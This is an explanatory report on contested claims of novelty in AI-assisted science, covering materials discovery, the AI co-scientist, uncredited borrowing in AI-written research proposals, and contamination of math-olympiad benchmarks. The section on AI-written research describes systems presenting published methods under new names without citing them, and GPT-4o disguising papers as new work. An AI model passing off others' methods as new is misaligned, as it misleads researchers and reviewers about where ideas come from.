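The journal corrected the paper a little over two years after publication. *Author Correction* says that readers had misinterpreted the claims of novelty, which were meant to say that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The corrected paper has a new title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. On PubMed Central, a short summary under the abstract still refers to 41 "novel compounds".

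The explanation doesn't fit the original text well. The 2023 paper described all the targets as new to the laboratory, but the same sentence added that 52 of them had no previous synthesis reports. That second claim was about the scientific literature, and it was wrong for many of the targets.

The team also re-analysed its diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. Of the 41 original successes, the team removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake and judged four others inconclusive, which left 36 successes out of 57 targets. Leeman and colleagues had examined a different set of 36 compounds, which included the one the team later removed and the two whose syntheses needed human help. The team still reports those two separately.

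Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of success. In the corrected paper, a synthesis is successful if it yields "an ordered or partially disordered version" of the target. By that standard, the A-Lab could make Mg₃NiO₄ with some human help. Leeman and colleagues say that it made a known solid solution, and both descriptions can be true.

The team and Leeman and colleagues disagree about what some of the samples contain. The team says that in all 36 cases it could fit the data satisfactorily only by including the target material. Leeman and colleagues had explained some of the same products entirely with known materials. For example, they think the supposed KMn₃O₆ is more likely to be one or more known oxides of potassium and manganese, perhaps K₀.₃MnO₂, which forms when potassium permanganate is heated above 800 degrees. The A-Lab had heated its sample to 1,000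 degrees. Diffraction alone may not resolve every such case, but the team no longer claims to have discovered 41 new materials.

### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

The A-Lab team had also checked its targets against calculations from Google DeepMind, whose GNoME project announced 2.2 million predicted new stable crystals on the same day. DeepMind singled out about 380,000 as the most stable. Leeman and colleagues looked at only a small part of GNoME's database but noticed the same problem with ordered versions of disordered materials.

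In a more general assessment published in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found "scant evidence" of compounds that combined novelty, credibility and utility. They also objected to calling the entries "materials", because nobody had shown that most of them could exist or do anything useful.

DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736, by the paper's count). These crystals are good evidence that GNoME can predict stable structures, but they don't count as its discoveries because people made them without its help.

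### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

Microsoft knew about this debate when it released MatterGen in January 2025. MatterGen works somewhat like an image generator. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually changes the elements, their positions and the repeating unit until they form a plausible crystal. A user can ask for a particular property. Microsoft's *MatterGen* describes a request for a bulk modulus (a measure of resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. One of the structures MatterGen produced was TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen.

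A team at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology made the material MatterGen proposed and measured a bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals, about 15 percent below the target. Microsoft called it "a novel material" and said its structure agreed with MatterGen's proposal, "with the caveat of compositional disorder between Ta and Cr", meaning that the tantalum and chromium atoms were randomly mixed over the same sites.

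Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that this disordered product is a known material. In 1971, chemists reported a compound with the same structure and equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and others published its detailed structure in 1972. The two structures look different because the groups of oxygen atoms around the metals point in different directions, but rotating one structure by 90 degrees makes them coincide. The dimensions of the repeating unit then differ by less than 1 percent, and the oxygen positions agree within measurement uncertainty.

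Juelsholt also re-analysed Microsoft's published diffraction data, starting from the 1972 structure, and got a better fit and a different composition. Tantalum should occupy 33 percent of the metal sites in TaCr₂O₆, and it occupies 50 percent in the 1971 compound. His figure for the Shenzhen sample is 43 percent, slightly closer to the old compound than to the predicted one.

Juelsholt traces the discrepancy to an impossible assumption in Microsoft's analysis, which treated the atoms as motionless. Real atoms vibrate, and this weakens the peaks. If a model leaves out the vibration, the program may compensate by changing the proportions of the elements. Juelsholt also found that chromium oxide made up 10 percent of the sample, compared with 2 percent in Microsoft's analysis. Adding that chromium to the chromium in the main compound gives about 1.8 chromium atoms for each tantalum atom, which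 is roughly consistent with the 2 in the intended formula. He cautions that he lacked details of the instrument and that his composition could also be wrong.

The reference collection that MatterGen's developers used to check whether predictions were new included the earlier, disordered version of the compound. The training data contained at least three ordered versions with equal amounts of the two metals. Juelsholt concludes that MatterGen can't reliably separate its predictions from its training data. The predicted TaCr₂O₆ is more like a blend of neighbouring examples than a copy of one, because it has twice as much chromium as tantalum and none of those entries does.

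Microsoft had tried to prevent this kind of mistake with a program that checks whether two ordered structures could be versions of the same disordered material, such as when they differ only in which of two similar elements occupies which site. But TaCr₂O₆ and the older compound contain the metals in different proportions, so swapping atoms can't turn one into the other. That may be why the program missed the match, although Juelsholt puts more weight on the different ways of describing the same crystal.

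Nobody is known to have reported the exact composition before, so one can still defend a narrow claim of novelty. Juelsholt acknowledges that chemists disagree about whether a new point in a known solid solution is a new material. He would count such a point as important if nobody had considered that combination of elements or region of compositions, or if the exact proportions gave it especially good properties. TaCr₂O₆ meets neither condition, because others had already mapped the series and the 1971 compound's bulk modulus, 181 gigapascals, is closer than TaCr₂O₆'s to the 200 that Microsoft asked for.

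Juelsholt did not contact MatterGen's developers before he published, so his paper includes no reply from them. He praises them for releasing the code and data that made his check possible. Apart from some iron oxides, which the developers had already said were probably ordered versions of disordered materials, he found no other published MatterGen prediction that matched a known compound. The case is therefore little help in estimating how often MatterGen repeats known materials, but Microsoft missed the match even for the one prediction it chose to verify in a laboratory.

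### Phage tails and the AI co-scientist

In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, which uses several instances of its Gemini model to generate, review and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, ran one of the first tests. They gave the system a puzzle about how genes spread between bacteria, whose answer they had found but not yet published.

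Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Some pieces of bacterial DNA, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), make their own shells but no tails, so they have to use the tails of phages. A phage tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so it was unclear how cf-PICIs had reached so many species.

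The researchers gave the system a page of background with the question and references to earlier work, including their own 2023 paper in *Cell Host & Microbe*. That paper had shown that cf-PICIs make their own shells, take their tails from phages and occur in very different kinds of bacteria. Its title says that they steal "bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". But at the time, the group assumed that a cf-PICI could use tails only from a phage infecting the same cell.

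The discovery that this assumption was wrong remained unpublished. Infected cells release shells without tails, and outside the cell these shells can attach to tails from phages that infect other species. The tail determines which bacteria the combined particle can enter.

After two days, the system's top hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many different phages and so widen their own host range. Penadés told the BBC he was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no. Many news reports contrasted the two days with the decade or so his group had spent on the problem. The comparison is unfair to the group, because much of that time went into experiments, which the system did not do, and into discoveries the system received as background.

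Penadés gave a more modest account to New Scientist in March 2025. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said, and the system had put the pieces together. The magazine suggested that the system might have succeeded because it missed the supposed restriction that had held the researchers back. The hypothesis was only a short step from the 2023 paper, but specialists had not taken that step for some time. Someone who already knew the answer had chosen the system's question and background, an advantage the specialists had lacked.

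The co-scientist's suggestions for treating liver fibrosis had clearer precedents. Google, working with Gary Peltz of Stanford University, reported that the system had proposed three classes of drug that affect how cells read their DNA. Drugs from two of the classes reduced signs of fibrosis in small clusters of human liver tissue. One class blocks enzymes called histone deacetylases, and the other blocks a protein called BRD4.

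Steven O'Reilly of Alcyomics, a British biotechnology company, told New Scientist that these drugs were already well established in research as treatments for fibrosis. "There is nothing new here," he said. Earlier papers support him on the general idea: researchers reported in 1999 that a histone deacetylase inhibitor suppressed the activation of the liver cells that produce scar tissue, and the title of a 2015 paper described BRD4 as a "novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis".

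Peltz's experiments still have some value. He had also chosen two targets himself, and drugs against those did not work in the same test. This suggests that the system chose sensibly from a large literature, although five targets are too few to compare its choices with his reliably. A good selection can help a researcher decide what to test next, but Google should have presented it as a selection from known candidates.

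### What counts as the same result

Mathematicians can treat two theorems as the same if each follows easily from the other. Readers could check on paper whether this holds for problem 397 and the Chinese contest question. A new proof of an old theorem can still be a separate contribution.

Two molecules are the same if they have the same atoms, joined by the same bonds and arranged the same way in space. A database search can usually check this in seconds, and by this standard Compound 1 was not ponatinib. But changing a single atom is enough to make a molecule new by this standard. Patent law also requires that the change would not have been obvious to a specialist, which is closer to what the argument about ponatinib was about.

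Solids don't have such a sharp boundary. The proportion of nickel in magnesium oxide can vary continuously, so one could claim any number of "new" compositions without learning anything. Leeman and colleagues therefore ask anyone who announces a new material to explain how it differs from similar known materials and, if the difference is in how the atoms are ordered, to show that they are actually ordered that way.

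Whether a hypothesis was already known depends on how precisely it is stated. The idea that cf-PICIs spread by using phage tails was in print in 2023, but not the idea that they pick up tails from other species' phages outside the cell. Similarly, the suggestion that histone deacetylase inhibitors might help against liver fibrosis was old, but the measurement of a particular drug's effect on Peltz's tissue clusters was new. An experiment that confirms an old hypothesis also adds knowledge, because a hypothesis can be in print for years without anyone knowing whether it is true.

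## How much AI-written research borrows from published papers without saying so?

Some AI systems write whole research proposals or papers, and some of these present published methods under new names. In Gupta and Pruthi's *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), 13 experts looked for the sources of 50 such documents. They traced 12 of them, or 24 percent, to earlier papers that the documents didn't credit, and those papers' authors agreed. The figure applies to language models from 2024 and mostly to research about language models. The experts didn't search proposals written by people, so there is no human rate to compare it with.

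### A search that assumed copying

Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals on twelve topics in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Gupta and Pruthi produced them with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the idea generator from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). For each topic, an expert received five proposals and chose three to examine. Two experts examined the other 14 documents, which the developers of two research systems had published to showcase their systems. Four came from the same idea generator, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI.

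Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to suspect that each proposal was a rephrased version of existing research and to look for the original. Only papers published by April 2024, Claude's training cut-off, counted. The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. For scores of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Of these, checked by a source author |
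|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point by point | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

The 24 percent consists of the twelve documents that still scored 4 or 5 after an author had replied. The six checked documents with a final score of 2 or 3 must have started higher, so the experts had overrated about a third of the matches that authors checked. Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors for another six documents with high scores. Including all six would raise the share to 36 percent. If authors had upheld two thirds of them, as they did with the checked documents, the share would be 32 percent.

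The showpieces did no better than the new proposals. Authors confirmed high scores for five of the 14 showpieces (36 percent) and seven of the 36 new proposals (19 percent), although these groups are too small for a firm comparison.

### An old method with a new vocabulary

One of the documents with a confirmed score of 5 is "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal for estimating how far to trust a language model's answers. The experts matched it to *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023).

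Lin and colleagues ask a model the same question several times. They then score the similarity of every pair of answers from 0 to 1, for instance by having a much smaller model judge whether one answer implies the other. These scores form a weighted adjacency matrix, a square table that describes a network in which each answer is a point and answers that agree have strong links. An answer with strong links to the others gets a high confidence score. If most links are weak, the model is uncertain about the question.

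Suppose a model answers a question about Zeus with "Olympia", "Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". The first two answers have a similarity of 0.9, the other pairs have 0.1, and each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. The rows of the similarity table then add up to 2, 2 and 1.2. Dividing by the number of answers gives confidence scores of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.4, so "Corinth" is the least trustworthy. One measure of overall uncertainty is 1 minus the average of all nine entries, or about 0.42.

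Gupta and Pruthi report that every component of the AI's proposal corresponds to a particular part of the paper by Lin and colleagues. The proposal uses the term "resonance graph" for what Lin and colleagues call a weighted adjacency matrix, so a search for "resonance" would probably not turn up the older paper.

Another confirmed 5, the AI Scientist's paper on "DualDiff", is less clear-cut. DualDiff runs two diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and blends their outputs with learned weights. The Switch Diffusion Transformer, published in March 2024, already combined several denoising paths, and Gupta and Pruthi consider its weighting mechanism identical to DualDiff's. But they call DualDiff's "diversity loss" only closely analogous to a term in the older paper, and they trace the idea of working at two resolutions to a different paper. A reader could reasonably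 have given DualDiff a 4, although the older paper's authors confirmed the match.

Neither match shows how the AI system arrived at its version. About half the time, the idea generator includes the titles and abstracts of ten retrieved papers in the model's input. The model may therefore have been given the source in its input or training data, or it may have reached the same method without it. Gupta and Pruthi call all the high scores plagiarism, but the scale measures overlap, not where an idea came from.

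The lack of credit is also partly due to the proposal template, which has fields for the problem, the method and the experiments, but none for references. The template doesn't explain why the AI Scientist failed to cite the Switch paper, since that system writes papers with reference lists and searched for citations in up to 20 rounds. A field for references might not have helped the proposals either. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models to write proposals with citations, the models typically named a few well-known papers.

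### Why earlier reviewers rated such ideas as novel

Si and colleagues had judged the same idea generator much more favourably. They paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each and compared these with 49 proposals that the generator ranked highest and 49 that one of the team picked from its output. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the human proposals an average of 4.84 for novelty, the generator's own selection 5.64 and the hand-picked selection 5.81. The review form defined 5 as too close to existing ideas for a new paper and 6 as probably different enough.

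The review form encouraged reviewers to search online for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why a method wasn't new. But reviewers weren't told to presume that a proposal had a hidden source. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, which also had to cover feasibility, likely effectiveness, excitement and overall quality. In the typical review, the reviewer had read several papers on the topic but published none. A method could therefore score well because the reviewer didn't know its source. "Semantic Resonance" got an average overall score of 6, which the form defines as "marginally above the acceptance threshold of major AI conferences".

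The names may also have made the AI proposals seem more novel. The generator produced titles such as "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition". Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite all the proposals in one style, but it had to keep the methods' names. The human proposals were often easier to trace to earlier work. One reviewer recognised a known technique called "program-of-thought" with a single extra step. A proposal that borrows this openly will seem less novel than one that renames everything, even if both borrow equally.

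This weakens the claim that the AI's ideas were more original than the human ones, but it doesn't show the opposite. Gupta and Pruthi examined four of the AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published and none of the human proposals. They confirmed a score of 5 for one and 4 for another. The human ideas may also not have been the writers' best, because 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot.

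### How an automatic novelty check works

Both research systems check their own ideas for novelty. A language model turns an idea into search phrases and sends them to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers. It then compares the idea with the titles and abstracts of the results, and it can try again with other phrases. The AI Scientist gets up to ten papers per search and can repeat the process up to ten times. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel. An idea therefore gets this label by default, whether no earlier paper exists or the search failed to find it.

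Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested this check with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked the AI Scientist for ways to save energy in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, and gave it two ideas to start from. It added ten more and labelled all twelve novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training models that splits each batch of examples into smaller portions.

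One of the ideas supplied to the AI Scientist was "e-fold cross-validation", which researchers had recently proposed under that name. The system labeled it novel, and its paper on the idea cited none of the existing work, although Semantic Scholar listed it. Beel and colleagues blame reliance on keywords, but that alone can't explain this case, because searching for the name would have found the papers. The system probably sent bad queries or misjudged the results.

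Beel and colleagues tested the AI Scientist in only one research area, on one dataset. In earlier trials, it did reject some ideas. They say some of the twelve ideas may be new to recommender systems, even if the techniques are old.

Si and colleagues' idea generator has a similar filter that compares each proposal with the ten most relevant papers it finds. This filter and a feasibility check together removed only about 1 percent of proposals. All 36 new proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's study had passed the filter, including the seven with confirmed matches.

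To find out which step fails, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, a task Claude refused. They then measured how often each model recognised the plagiarism.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

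Finding the source is evidently harder than recognising it. If the models judged equally well once they had the right paper, Claude's searches found it about 58 percent of the time and GPT-4o's about 77 percent. GPT-4o probably did better from memory because it had written the disguised proposals itself.

OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, did worse, detecting none of the 36 disguised proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. For the real documents with confirmed matches, OpenScholar listed the source once and Turnitin never did.

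Gupta and Pruthi think that real proposals are harder to catch than these disguised ones, each of which had a single source. In one case, the Semantic Scholar check caught a disguised proposal because it repeated the original's claims of an 85 percent saving in computing and of training in one day on a single graphics processor. A real proposal usually has no results to copy. But GPT-4o was instructed to hide the source even from experts, which an ordinary research agent is not. The test also contained no original proposals, so it didn't measure how often the checks would raise a false alarm.

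### Objections to the 24 percent

With only 50 documents, 12 matches would be compatible with a true share of about 14 to 37 percent, even if the sample were random. It was not random, because the experts chose which three of the five proposals to examine. Their instructions stated the hypothesis that the proposals contained "significant traces of plagiarism" and asked for strong examples to support it, which could have led the experts to pick the most suspicious proposals and score them too high.

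Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge the risk of bias and rely on the source authors to correct it. The six lowered scores show that these authors didn't simply agree with the experts, although people may be inclined to recognise their own work in someone else's. The experts could also have undercounted, because they had limited time and could easily have missed a source, and no source author checked the documents the experts scored low. Gupta and Pruthi therefore regard their result as a probable lower bound, but the study can't show whether overcounting or undercounting was the larger error.

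A more serious problem is that the study has no human baseline. If 13 experts searched 50 proposals by doctoral students just as suspiciously, they would surely find some uncredited overlap there too. Reviewers told Si and colleagues that many human ideas applied or slightly changed existing techniques. The 24 percent figure is evidence that AI-written proposals need checking, but not that they borrow more than human ones do.

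It is also unclear where building on earlier work ends and borrowing begins. A score of 4 means that much of a method is a mixture of two or three earlier ones, which is also true of much ordinary research. One reviewer for Si and colleagues considered a human proposal that combined two well-studied techniques "reasonably novel", provided nobody had combined them before. Gupta and Pruthi's experts might have given the same proposal a 4. This objection applies less to the seven documents (14 percent) with a confirmed 5.

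### Newer research agents

All these figures come from models that are more than two years old, so we can't assume they apply to the agents of 2026. Later models search the literature much better, as GPT-5 showed by finding published solutions to Erdős problems. An agent that used this ability to look for earlier sources of its own ideas, and then cited them, might borrow less without acknowledgment.

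In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, so much material that Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had reviewed, but they don't claim that everything is new, so their work gives no newer figure to compare with the 24 percent. They have released the agents' output unedited, as it stood on 25 September 2026, so other people can search it for uncredited sources.

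## Did models score well on olympiad problems because they had seen them?

Some models did score higher on published contests because the problems were in their training data. Given the first 60 percent of each problem in a popular test set, one model could reproduce the rest word for word for more than half of them. But this can't explain good results on contests held after a model's release, and those results have improved too. In March 2026, a Google model released the month before scored 74 percent on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model a year earlier had scored less than 5 percent.

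Companies cite contest scores as evidence that a model can work out mathematics it hasn't seen. If the scores came from memory, there would be more reason to suspect that the same model had also recalled its proof of a supposedly open problem.

### How contest problems get into training data

Researchers often test models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Each year it has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark the answers. Enthusiasts post the problems and worked solutions on websites such as Art of Problem Solving. Copies reach public datasets within days, according to *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026).

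Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that public code repositories also store test problems with their official solutions. A developer who downloads much of the web will collect such copies unintentionally, and removing them all is notoriously hard.

Developers add other contest problems to the training data on purpose. NuminaMath, a public collection, contains 860,000 contest problems with solutions. Developers also have models rephrase old problems, change the numbers or write extra solutions to produce more training data. A filter that deletes pages with the exact wording of a test problem will miss these rewrites.

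A problem can even be online before the contest that uses it, because students discuss homework and puzzles on forums, and an organiser may later choose nearly the same question without knowing it was posted. Old contest questions can also reappear as research problems, as happened with a 2012 Chinese test and Erdős problem 397.

### How much a leak raises a score

Suppose a test has 30 problems, and 6 of them were in a model's training data with their answers. The model reproduces those 6 answers and solves half of the other 24 problems, so it gets 18 right and scores 60 percent. Without the leak, it would presumably have solved half of all 30 problems and scored 50 percent, so the leak added ten percentage points.

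The same leak matters less for a stronger model, because the model would have solved most of the leaked problems anyway.

| Score without a leak | Score if one problem in five leaked |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 95% | 96% |

This calculation assumes that the leaked problems are as hard as the rest and that the model remembers every answer. If mostly easy problems leaked, the effect is smaller.

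### Old contests against new ones

One way to look for contamination without access to the training data is to compare models' scores on an old contest and a new one. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2024 problems had been online for a year when the 2025 contest took place.

One year's contest can be harder than another's, so the comparison adjusted for difficulty using students' results. For example, if the best tenth of students solved at least 10 problems one year and 11 the next, a model that solved 11 in the second year should have solved about 10 in the first. Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than expected from this comparison, often by 10 to 20 percent. QwQ-Preview-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, exceeded its expected score by about 40 percent. The gap was much smaller for the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT),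 probably because that contest is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data.

The gap could have other causes. Different problems are hard for models and for students. On the 2025 contests, the models averaged 69 percent in number theory and 65 percent in algebra, but only 56 percent in geometry and 49 percent in combinatorics. A contest with more algebra would suit models better, and the students' results wouldn't correct for this. All the models also took the same two contests, so a quirk of either one would affect many of them. With only 30 problems, a single problem is worth more than three percentage points. Such a quirk can't easily explain QwQ-Preview-32B's result, though, because it should have helped similar models about as much.

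Developers may also have used AIME 2024 to choose between versions of a model. This can raise the score on that contest even if none of its problems were in the training data.

The new contest also showed that some models could solve problems they hadn't seen. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, solved 82 percent of the AIME problems from February 2025, close to the 84 percent that Balunovic and colleagues give for the top 1 percent of students. GPT-4o, an older kind of model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, solved 12 percent.

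### New contests can contain old problems

Balunovic and colleagues also used an AI research tool to search the web for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. It found 8 of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem in similar form.

The first AIME problem asked for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 97 is divisible by 17. A question on Quora asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. These are the same question, because in base b "17" means b + 7 and "97" means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 must divide 56. If b is greater than 9, then b + 7 is 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. A model that had memorized a solution to the Quora question would only have to select the bases greater than 9 and add them.

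Some of the other matches are looser. Problem 17 is to find when one expression in n divides another, and the matching thread on Mathematics Stack Exchange is about the same question for different expressions. The same trick works for both, but someone who had seen the thread would still have to work out the answer to Problem 17. Students prepare for contests by studying similar problems, so it is debatable whether such a match counts as a leak.

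Balunovic and colleagues had argued that new contests provide clean tests because organisers check their problems for originality. But eight of the 30 problems had matches, so these checks miss a good deal. Balunovic and colleagues think the matches hardly affected the results because most were among the easier problems. That is plausible for strong models, but weaker models may have gained more.

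### Completing a problem from its beginning

A more direct test is to show a model the first part of a problem and see whether it can write the rest. One problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems, asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Wu and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, which don't include 2²⁴ or give any way to guess it. The model wrote the rest of the question and then the correct answer, 7.

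The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after reading the first 60 percent.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems from an easier US contest) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets came out after both models. The 20 percent for AIME 2024 is 6 problems out of 30, which supports the comparison of old and new contests.

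A model can sometimes reproduce the end of a problem exactly without having been trained on it, because contest problems often end in stock phrases. Given the first 80 percent of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of five problems exactly and Llama3.1-8B did so for three, although neither could have been trained on them. Such chance matches are rare when the models are given only 60 percent.

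A model may have memorized a question but not its answer, so Wu and colleagues also counted correct answers. Over 16 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3 percent correct on AIME 2024 when given the whole problem and 14.2 percent when given only the first 40 percent of the text. On AIME 2025, it averaged 6.9 percent with the whole problem and zero with the partial one. So most of its success on AIME 2024 didn't depend on having the whole question. This doesn't prove that it had memorized the answers, since it could have reproduced the missing text and then solved the problem.

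A high completion rate is stronger evidence of contamination than a low rate is of its absence. Qwen3-14B, a later model, completed 43.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems before developers trained it further to answer users, but only 7.4 percent afterward. The further training probably changed the model's tendency to continue a text more than it changed what the model had memorized. Most people use commercial models only after such training, so a completion test could easily miss contamination in them. The test also misses problems that appeared in the training data only in different wording.

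Larger models seem to memorize more. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the raw Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights completed 22, 32 and 44 percent of the problems. But none of them completed an AIME 2025 problem this way, although the models came out after the contest. So a model can be newer than a contest without having memorized its wording.

### Better scores from random rewards

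Contamination can also mislead research on how to train models. In a common method, a program gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers had been surprised to find that Qwen2.5 models improved on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues confirmed this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but found that Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved its performance, but random ones did not do so reliably.

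One proposed explanation is that the training method limits each change in a token's probability to about a fifth of its current value. A token with probability 0.5 has to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already considers very likely, including any answers it has memorized.

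Some of the improvement came from the model getting used to the standard chat format. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 percent on MATH-500 with that format and 72.2 percent without it. The arithmetic problems also differ from MATH-500 in type as well as age, since they are long calculations, while MATH-500 has word problems, geometry and algebra. The contrast in results supports contamination, but it doesn't rule out that random rewards bring out useful habits the model already had.

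### Changing the numbers or the method

Researchers can also alter a known problem and see whether the model still solves it. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems from the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from and altered each in two ways. The original method still works after the simple alteration but fails after the hard one.

In the problem about 2²⁴, replacing 24 with 36 is a simple alteration, because one can still count the divisors of the exponent and leave out 1, which gives 8. A hard alteration would be to ask how many integers n greater than 1 have a perfect nth power, other than 1, that divides 2²⁴. The wording is similar, but every n from 2 to 24 now works, so the answer is 23. A model that had learned to count divisors for such questions would wrongly answer 7.

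*MATH-Perturb* reports that accuracy fell on the hard alterations by 16.5 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models sometimes applied a familiar method where it no longer worked. But both *MATH-Perturb* and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) acknowledge that the altered problems are also harder, and people would presumably do worse on them too. The drop therefore combines the effects of memory and difficulty.

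*Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) avoids some of this problem by making milder changes. It tests models on 100 questions from the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, and on five sets of variations of those questions. Accuracy was lower on the variations, by 37.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, 36 percent for GPT-4o and 17 percent for o1-preview. These figures appear to be shares of each model's original score, so a drop from 40 to 25 percent would count as 37.5 percent.

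Memorization is a more likely explanation here, but not the only one. Problem writers choose numbers that make a calculation work out neatly, so changing them can make it longer and easier to get wrong. Altered problems can also hide contamination. Balunovic and colleagues argue that a mildly altered problem still needs the same reasoning, so a model that has memorized the published solution can follow it with the new numbers.

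The effect seems to be smaller for stronger models. In a test of symbolic mathematics by the Ramanujan Machine project, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were leading models in 2025, lost much less accuracy on altered problems than other models did. The test didn't use olympiad problems.

### From 5 percent to 98 percent on the USA olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems and requires full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on the 2025 problems. The best model released before the contest scored just under 5 percent, about 2 points out of 42.

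The low USAMO scores showed that the models couldn't write rigorous proofs, but they are weak evidence that such models were already doing well on the AIME because they had seen the problems. A model can find a correct whole number by spotting a pattern or trying many cases, which earns full marks on the AIME but hardly any on the USAMO. The USAMO problems are also much harder.

Models did much better at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2025. Liu reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Former medallists, not the IMO, graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which the IMO certified. Neither model was public at the time. Balunovic and colleagues tried public models on the same problems, letting each model write 32 proofs per problem and choose one. The best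 of them, GPT-5, still scored only 16 points, 3 short of a bronze medal. All these models faced the same new problems, so having seen them is unlikely to explain the difference between 16 and 35.

Public models caught up within months. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, includes results from the December 2025 Putnam. The organisers provided the problems at the time of the contest, and the official jury graded the solutions, knowing that a model had written them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, using software that has it check and improve its own proofs, scored 86 percent, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

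The table compares these results with those on the USAMO of March 2026, where people reviewed all the grades.

| Contest | Model | Score | Release of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | Best of the earlier models | under 5% | Before the contest |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | Before the contest |
| IMO 2025 | GPT-5 | 38% | The following month |
| Putnam 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 86% | Before the contest |
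| USAMO 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | The month before |
| USAMO 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | The month before |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% | The same month |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | The following month |

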